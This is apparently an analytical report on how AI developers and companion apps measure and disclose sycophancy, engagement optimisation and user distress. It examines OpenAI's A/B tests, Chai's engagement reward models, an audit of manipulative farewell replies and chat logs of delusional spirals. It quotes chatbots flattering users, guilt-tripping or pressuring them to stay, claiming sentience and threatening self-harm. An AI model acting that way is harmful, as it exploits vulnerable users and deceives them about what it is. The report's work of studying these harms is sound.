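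OpenAI called the online figures preliminary, and they are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 69% fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. Less flattery is good either way, but the figures measure only what ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether fewer users became dependent or deluded.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that this may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term. The worry is reasonable, because judging a model by a score close to the one it trained on would repeat the mistake of the thumbs ratings. Outside studies make it less likely that GPT-5 and its successors have only learned to flatter less noticeably. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man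 era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

Later announcements contain less detail. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising people's messages differs from sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* followed up on a promise of better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

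In 2026 OpenAI began to mention live tests of such risks in its system cards, but without giving figures. In March it wrote that it had reviewed safety during "online experimentation" with GPT-5.3 Instant and had not observed an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, extends the statement to mental health and emotional reliance. This is progress since HH, because OpenAI now checks its live tests for some of the harms it previously ignored.

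*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August card, describes a case where more detail would help. OpenAI tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. It broke OpenAI's safety policy in 9.9% of responses, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and it released the model.

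As in April 2025, one kind of test pointed to a problem and an A/B test did not. The A/B result is stronger evidence this time because the test checked for the harm in question. The simulations, which OpenAI says do not represent ordinary traffic, may well exaggerate a problem that real users rarely meet. But the A/B test may have been too small to detect an increase. If "did not observe an increase" means that OpenAI found no statistically significant increase, a test with 10,000 users per arm would produce that result about two times in three even if the rate of a sign had doubled from 0.07%. OpenAI said in March, May and August that it would investigate the differences between its offline and online results.

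OpenAI can also test a model without exposing users to it. In April 2026, before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using a sample that resembled real traffic and had identifying details removed. This method can show how a model would respond to the kinds of things people say, but not how people would react, so it cannot replace a live test for influence. For the live tests it already runs, OpenAI could publish the number of users in each arm, the number of responses it flagged, and a confidence interval for the difference between arms. These totals need not identify anyone, and they would let outsiders tell whether an update was safe or the test was too small to detect the danger.

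## Companion apps: engagement experiments and tests of farewell messages

Companion apps offer chatbots that play friends, partners or fictional characters. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers have at least as much reason as OpenAI to care whether users stay and come back. Some companies have published A/B tests of changes that got people to talk to chatbots for longer. Researchers outside the industry have tested how the apps reply when a user says goodbye, which is a narrower subject but closer to manipulation.

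### How Chai selected engaging replies

Chai Research runs a companion app that had millions of daily users in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the small open model GPT-J, wrote four candidate replies to each message. A second model, called a reward model, scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Chai trained the reward model on what users did after millions of earlier replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote back instead of ending the conversation.

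This rule penalises appropriate goodbyes. If a user says she is going to bed and leaves after the chatbot wishes her good night, the chatbot's reply counts as a failure. If the chatbot instead says it has a secret to tell her and she asks what it is, the reply counts as a success. A reward model could learn from this to score replies that delay a user's departure above replies that accept it, even if no one at Chai intended that. The experiments did not test whether this happened.

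Chai randomly assigned users to the app with or without a reward model. Short tests, usually lasting 12 hours, measured the average number of messages users sent per conversation. Longer tests followed groups of about 10,000 new users for 30 days and measured retention, the share still using the app on the last day. One 30-day test compared reward models that Chai trained to predict different things.

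| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first reward model did best on conversation length and worst on retention, though each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is only suggestive. One possible reason is that people come back for replies they like but may also answer replies they dislike. A company choosing between these versions would have had to decide whether it wanted longer conversations or higher retention, apart from whether either was good for users.

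The sizes of the gains are hard to interpret. Irvine and colleagues claim in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in their main results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. They also report only relative changes in retention, without the underlying rates.

Star ratings and requests for a different reply were the tests' closest measures of users' welfare. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of those ratings were four stars, the maximum. The company did not measure whether users became lonelier, slept less or wished they had stopped sooner.

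### Later company experiments

GPT-J is primitive by today's standards, but companies have since used similar measures. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) acknowledges that retention may not match what really matters, then proposes measuring engagement by the average time spent per visiting user.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight new versions of the model between August 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. Seven of them increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in "breadth" (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in "depth" (how much they used them if they used them at all).

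The depth measure leaves out people who did not use the characters during the test, so if a new version put off casual users, average depth would rise even if nobody chatted more. Breadth usually rose as well, so this effect probably explains little of Meta's gains.

Meta had overtrained the failed version to score well on its reward model. That version used far more emoji, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%, which led Meta to adjust its training. If the same mistake had produced a model that made users feel guilty for leaving, engagement might have risen, and only Meta's separate safety checks could have caught the problem.

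Slingshot AI came closer to measuring welfare in a test of Ash, a mental-health chatbot rather than a companion app. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) report the test in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. The company trained a new version of Ash on a weighted mix of 26 signals, such as users gaining an insight, expressing appreciation or coming back. It then compared the new version with the old one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each. The new version raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its conversations also contained more positive emotion and more insight, as well as more agreement with the chatbot, according to labels assigned by language models.

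Before the live test, the team tried other goals on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone produced a predicted gain in retention 95% as large as the full mix did. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these users were disclosing less, though on a company dashboard the chatbot could appear to be calming them. The team chose not to use such narrow goals on real users because of the risk to vulnerable people. The live test did not measure symptoms of depression, which the team says is impractical at this scale, so it does not establish that Ash's users got better.

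### Two hundred goodbyes on each of six apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six companion apps that did not require the companies' permission or data. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers checked the replies for six manipulative tactics.

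| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to leave, for example by grabbing her arm | 13% |
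| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; with Flourish, it is 31%. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", although no real user was saying goodbye.

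Simulated users let researchers test every app in nearly the same way without exposing anyone to harm. But they cannot reproduce a relationship of several months, and De Freitas and colleagues started each conversation from scratch. On three of the apps, the researchers also chose popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous lover will probably object when the user leaves, and some users may have chosen it for that reason. The rates for those apps therefore depend partly on which characters were selected.

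The definition of manipulation is also broad. It includes "premature exit" replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the end of an evening. We cannot know how unusual these replies are without a comparison to human goodbyes. Excluding them would lower the average for the five apps from 37% to about 25%, which is still high, and some of the remaining tactics are hard to defend. A chatbot that says "I exist solely for you" and begs the user to stay deceives her about what it is and exploits her sympathy.

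The audit does not show what causes the replies. Designers might have instructed the models to keep users from leaving, training for engagement might have encouraged it, or the models might have learned it from fiction. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had published a training method that rewards keeping people talking. This is some evidence that such training isn't the cause, but Chai may have changed its system since 2023, and its competitors may train harder for engagement without publishing anything. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to explain why.

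### Whether the replies keep people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 paid participants. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, chose a goodbye from a list, and got either a plain farewell or one of the manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer. The strongest was fear of missing out, in which Jessie said she wanted to say "one more thing". People who got this reply sent another 3.6 messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after a plain farewell. The difference in messages was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a single sentence. With the other tactics, people sent 0.9 to 1.6 messages and stayed for 42 to 63 seconds. The abstract's claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" sounds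 more dramatic than an extra minute or so because the comparison is with a plain farewell, after which people did almost nothing.

The paper attributes these effects to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The evidence for curiosity is good for the reply that plays on fear of missing out. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who got that reply rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 in the control group, while both groups rated their enjoyment at about 57. The tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond.

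The evidence that anger kept people writing is weaker. Angrier participants sent more messages, but they rated their feelings after the conversation, so a long and irritating exchange could have caused the anger. Politeness may matter as much as anger. When the researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied, 43% of the replies were polite and only 15% were hostile. Three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. An engagement metric would count all their messages, including "You can't stop me", as extra use.

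In a final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using the app and read one of the replies. Coercive restraint raised their intention to quit the app from 46 to 74 out of 100. Fear of missing out did not raise it significantly, even though people rated that reply more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that ran A/B tests on return visits might therefore drop the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

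### What this means for real users

The apps in the audit used these tactics in 2025, and the experiments show that the tactics can keep people talking. To know how much the tactics affect real users, we would also need to know how often users say goodbye and how they respond when they actually want to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues searched conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot. The figure was about 12% both for Flourish and for an earlier study of loneliness. It exceeded half in very long conversations, though these are also more likely to include a word like "bye" for some other reason. None of the data came from the five apps that used the tactics.

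The time a user loses to manipulative replies depends heavily on how often she chats and says goodbye. As a rough estimate, someone who has 100 conversations a month, says goodbye in 12 of them and gets a manipulative reply to 37% of those goodbyes would get about four such replies. If each kept her for an extra 82 seconds, as the strongest tactic did in the experiment, she would lose about six minutes a month. On the same assumptions, someone who has 300 conversations and says goodbye in half of them would lose about an hour and a quarter.

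The true effect could be much smaller, because the participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and had no reason of their own to leave. It could also be larger, because they had chatted with Jessie for at most 15 minutes, while some users consider their companion a partner.

Lost minutes may be the wrong measure of harm. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions as young adults. Most also shared parts of their chats. One participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, but said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". Another tried to break up with a possessive character, and it threatened to kill itself. She said this made her afraid to try such a relationship again. In the company's data, she would appear as a user who left, so the threat would look like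 a failed attempt to retain her rather than a harm.

These interviews show that such pressure reaches real people, but not how many, since the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online. Other work from 2026 extends the audits but doesn't repeat the farewell test. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) put simulated users with detailed personas through longer conversations with Replika. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five companion apps and found many dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests.

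Engagement alone is poor evidence of manipulation. In Chai's tests, adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster server would presumably lengthen them without manipulating anyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, though few people would call a word game manipulative. Good engagement figures also don't rule out manipulation, as with OpenAI's update.

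Conversation logs could help, but only with a suitable comparison. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, but people who want longer conversations may be more likely to exchange such messages.

Companies could measure the effect of farewells much more directly. A system like Chai's already writes several candidate replies, so when a user says goodbye, it could choose at random between one that pressures the user to stay and a plain goodbye. A safer version would give a random group only plain goodbyes and leave everyone else's app unchanged, so nobody would face more pressure than they already do. The company could then compare how long people stayed, whether they came back, and whether they later said they had stayed longer than they wanted. Outsiders cannot run this experiment,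 but regulators may be able to find out whether a company has. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an inquiry into companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission opened in September 2025.

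## What companies publish about their users and what they hold back

Developers also release figures about their users in blog posts, usually with much less detail than the papers described so far. These figures can be the only public estimate of how many people show signs of a problem. Outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the underlying conversations, and they see only the figures a company chose to publish.

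### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how common three problems are in a given week.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

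ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The three groups overlap, so we can't add their counts together.

The figures depend heavily on their definitions. On suicide, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The first row covers possible emergencies, and OpenAI treats isolated delusions as less severe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a Toronto recruiter who was told by ChatGPT that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. He might not have been counted there, although his case is closer to manipulation than many that would be.

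According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team got these figures by analysing a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI does not give the sample size or the error rate, but it warns that its system accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The system must also miss some people, so the true figure could be well below or well above the published one.

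According to the post, more than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and those who rated responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether the users were ill, so their agreement is not a check on the 0.07%. It is hard to interpret even as a measure of how consistently they judged responses, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often they disapproved. Two clinicians who each disapproved of half the responses would agree 50% of the time by chance, but if each disapproved of a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, which is only slightly below 71%.

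Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers people who might be susceptible, while OpenAI's figure counts people who showed signs in one week, so both could be right. Neither measures how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some of the 560,000 would have been ill without ChatGPT and it may have helped others.

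### How much the new model improved

The same post announced that an update to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT's responses much safer. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses to hard cases, rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
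| Share of acceptable responses to hard cases, scored automatically, for the previous and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The automatic scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Two equally good models might each fail in a random 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If a company tested both only on the conversations the old model had failed, the old one would score 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, but it would also have favored the new model.

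OpenAI also used its written descriptions of good and bad responses to train the model and to measure its progress, so its measurements may overstate the improvement. The clinicians' ratings are less exposed to that problem and are probably the best guide to how much the responses improved. They show smaller improvements, of 39% to 52%, even though they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside evaluators, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

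### Anthropic's report on personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures what Claude did but not how its users felt. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then identified 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

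Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the responses were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they came up much more often than spirituality. By these figures, conversations about relationships accounted for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations.

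The spirituality figure may partly reflect the difficulty of defining sycophancy about faith. If a grieving man asks whether he should keep talking to his late wife in prayer, a respectful answer could look like a failure to push back. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the labels by hand, using conversations users had agreed to share, but the post does not give error rates by subject.

Anthropic suggests that Claude gives in when users argue with it, but its figures on pushback explain very little of why sycophancy is more common in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects, and the sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with pushback and 9% in those without. If pushback raises the chance of sycophancy by nine percentage points, six more points of pushback would add only about half a point to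 the rate for relationships, which is 16 points above the overall rate. Claude's habit of accepting a one-sided account is a more likely cause, unless pushback has a far stronger effect when the subject is a relationship.

To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations based on the ways users push back. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Anthropic used this data to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested them on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. As in OpenAI's tests, choosing conversations where earlier models had failed may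 have made the newer ones look better by comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

It also says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Only 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere. Some said they had turned to AI because they could not get or afford a professional, so even those who received a sycophantic answer might otherwise have received none.

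### Why two companies' rates cannot be ranked

Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, but these are a small category, so the sycophantic ones make up only about 0.18% of the 639,000 conversations it started with. A company could truthfully publish either number, though the 25% makes sycophancy sound far more alarming than emotional attachment, which was reported in 0.15% of users.

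The time window and the severity threshold can change a rate, as can the choice between counting users and counting conversations, discussed earlier. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, who each have five conversations a week and send ten messages per conversation. In any week, 100 users each show clear signs of a crisis in two conversations, in three messages per conversation. Another 400 each show mild signs in a single message.

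| What the company counts | Clear signs only | Clear or mild signs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a week | 0.012% | 0.02% |
| Conversations in a week | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Users in a week | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Users in four weeks, if different people are affected each week | 0.4% | 2% |

The largest of the eight rates is more than 160 times the smallest, and all eight describe the same chatbot. If the same people were affected every week, the last row would match the one above it. OpenAI's weekly figures don't show whether the 560,000 people are mostly the same from one week to the next.

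Converting the companies' figures to a common unit usually requires facts that nobody has published. In the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues, about 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.083%) showed severe attachment. If Claude's users averaged five conversations a week and affected users showed attachment in every conversation, 0.083% of users would be affected. If each affected user showed it in only one conversation, the share would be about 0.42%. ChatGPT's 0.15% falls between the two, so we can't tell which chatbot has the larger share of attached users. The companies also measure different things, since Anthropic's figure covers only severe cases and OpenAI's covers "potentially heightened" attachment.

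Even one company's figures can be hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, while the guidance report found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations a few months later. The second study counted a different behaviour in a narrower set of conversations, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that Claude got worse.

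### Questions that companies do not ask

In March 2025, OpenAI could not have published a rate of distress among its users because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of it. That month, Sam Altman and other leaders at the company received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these emails were among the first signs of trouble.

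OpenAI staff had seen the risk much earlier. Around 2020, the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some users became distressed when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

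In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It called this rare but gave no figure, and said it was still developing tools to detect distress. The study with MIT gave it some basis for the claim about dependency, but it is less clear how the company could have known that failures to recognise delusions were rare. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, but this count does not establish a rate either.

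Companies may also avoid measuring a harm because knowing about it could count against them in court. Sattizahn (2025), a former researcher at Meta, told the US Senate in written answers that the company's lawyers had blocked entire studies on sensitive subjects because knowing what the data showed would be "risky" for Meta. This is one former employee's account, but Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* gives it some support. It reports that unredacted court documents show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company has spent more than a decade researching the issues that matter most.

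### Results that companies keep to themselves

The best-documented case of a withheld result also comes from social media. In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the results, citing a filing by lawyers for US school districts. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

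The filing alleges that Meta then ended the research without publishing it and blamed the result on negative media coverage of the company. According to the filing, one staff researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The filing also claims that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

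Stone says Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts quoted by Legal Reader, he calls it a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and says it failed to do so. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) quotes his summary of the pilot, that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

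This is a reasonable scientific objection. Meta could test it by checking whether people who did not think Facebook was bad for them also felt better after quitting. If they did, expectations would not explain the whole result. Outsiders cannot make this comparison, because the underlying documents were not public when the allegations appeared and Meta moved to strike them. Fast Company South Africa also quotes Meta's defence that the result merely confirmed published deactivation studies. If so, Meta could have published the result with a warning about expectations, with little harm to its reputation.

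International Business Times UK noted in July 2026 that none of these claims had been tested at trial. The next month, Meta agreed to pay US states up to $16.7 billion to settle a related case, ending the trial in its second week. Khaleej Times' *Meta agrees to pay $16.7 billion settlement to US states* (2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the settlement needed court approval.

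After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that whistleblowers leaked or lawsuits made public. The catalogue establishes that Meta knew much more than it had published. But it could be as unrepresentative of Meta's research as a company's own selection, because whistleblowers and opposing lawyers have good reason to choose damaging studies.

The reported dispute at OpenAI was about economics, not influence on users. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on its economic team, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, summarising a report by WIRED, says he described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says OpenAI had become more guarded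 about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a sensible aim, but if OpenAI used it to decide what to publish, the company would hold back findings that nobody knows how to act on. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

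A company can mislead people this way without publishing anything false. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a rare harm, and each A/B test has a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase, as in the earlier example. If the company runs five tests, the chance that at least one misses the increase and gives the company a reassuring result to publish is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or more than 99%.

### True figures with something missing

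Companies sometimes publish results without a number that would change how people interpret them. According to Khaleej Times, Instagram head Adam Mosseri admitted at the states' trial that he had promoted new safety tools for teenagers without disclosing that few teenagers had used them in early testing. Parents who heard about the tools would probably have assumed that teenagers were using them.

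OpenAI's October post is much more open than that, but it puts the 65% to 80% improvement in its first paragraph and the share of users in distress further down. OpenAI also calls the conversations "extremely rare" without stating that 0.07% of its users is more than half a million people. A fair summary would include both the percentage, which helps a user judge her own risk, and the number of people, which matters more to a government deciding whether to act.

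### Companies that publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them. OpenAI and MIT reported that heavy users of ChatGPT did worse. OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed in a blog post that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Anthropic reported the 38% when it could have reported only the 9%. It was even more self-critical in the disempowerment study, which described rising rates that the company could not fully explain.

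Published figures are weaker evidence about what companies hold back. OpenAI released its distress figures with a safer model, and Anthropic released its sycophancy figures with improved models. Fixing a problem before announcing it is often responsible, but if companies usually do this, the harms least likely to become public are the ones they have not solved or would lose money by solving.

Critics can make companies more reluctant to publish by treating every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should not release its user research, because he had learned from a famous leak that people would misinterpret it. His conclusion is convenient for Meta but unconvincing, since outsiders are more likely to misread research when they have only fragments of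 it. He is right, though, that openness can hurt a company. One that measures users' dependence and publishes the rate will get worse headlines than a competitor that never measured it.

### Committing to publish in advance

Companies could reduce selective publication by registering their studies, as researchers in medicine and psychology often do. Registering a study means publicly posting its question, sample and method before it begins. If no results appear, others can ask what happened to them. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, the public could have asked about it in 2020 instead of learning of it from a lawsuit.

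Registration is harder to enforce for conversation logs because the company already has the data, so it could run an analysis privately and register it only if it liked the result. One solution is to register analyses of conversations that have not happened yet. In March, for example, the company could commit to measuring emotional dependence in the first week of June, and file the classifier's instructions, the sample size and the threshold for a serious case. If publishing the instructions would help people evade a safety system, the company could leave them with an independent body until it published the results.

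This would not help with questions the company never asks. For those, developers could publish the same set of measures every quarter, with outside researchers choosing some of them. Each report should include the number of users sampled and how often human reviewers agreed with the classifier. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because its methods will change. It could apply the old and new methods to data from the same week. If the old method gave 0.07% and the new one 0.10%, readers would know the difference came from the method and not from users.

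Companies that report on a fixed schedule have a reason to make their classifiers stricter, because that is the easiest way to lower the published rate. An honest company is also at a disadvantage if its competitors publish nothing, which is a reason to require all large developers to report. An independent auditor could help with the first problem by running the same classifier on each new sample. Meta's settlement shows that a large company will accept outside monitoring under enough pressure. ConsumerAffairs' *Meta agrees to $16.68 billion settlement over claims its platforms harmed children* reports that an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and that most of the terms will last ten years. An auditor at a chatbot developer could also compare the company's internal list of studies with its public register and report how many were missing from the register.

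## Donated chat histories and public conversation collections

Users can give researchers data that developers don't share. ChatGPT lets people download their chat history, and some give the file to a research team, a practice called data donation. Other conversations are already public because people used a free chatbot that publishes its logs or created public links to their chats. Unlike the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot, researchers can read all of this text and check their labels against it, but they have little control over whose text they get.

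### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Jared Moore and colleagues, March 2026) draws on the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report such harm. The histories contain 391,562 messages exchanged with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o where the model is known.

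After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote descriptions of 28 patterns, which it calls codes. One code covers users expressing romantic interest, and another covers chatbots claiming to have feelings. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and the team counted high scores as matches.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy, over 80% in one place and over 70% in another. One participant supplied 31% of all messages and two supplied almost half, so any percentage of the total depends heavily on those two people. All 19 histories contained signs of delusions because the team left out those that didn't.

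The definition of sycophancy is broad. It includes restating what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages, and telling users that their ideas have grand significance, which they did in 37.5%. A chatbot that sums up a tax question before answering it might well match the first code. We can't tell how unusual 80% is without applying the same codes to ordinary conversations.

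To check Gemini's labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, half of them flagged by Gemini and half chosen at random, and had three people label each one. Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the paper also reports Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from chance. Here pₑ is about 0.489, which gives a kappa of 0.566. The human raters scored 0.613 with one another on a similar measure, so Gemini was almost as consistent with them as they were among themselves.

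Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that people considered matches, but it flagged 116 that people did not consider matches. People confirmed 13 of its 14 flags for claims of sentience, so the reported rate for that code is fairly reliable. They confirmed 4 of 13 for grand significance. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true rate would be about 12% rather than 37.5%. However, 13 messages is a small sample, and the raters often disagreed about this code.

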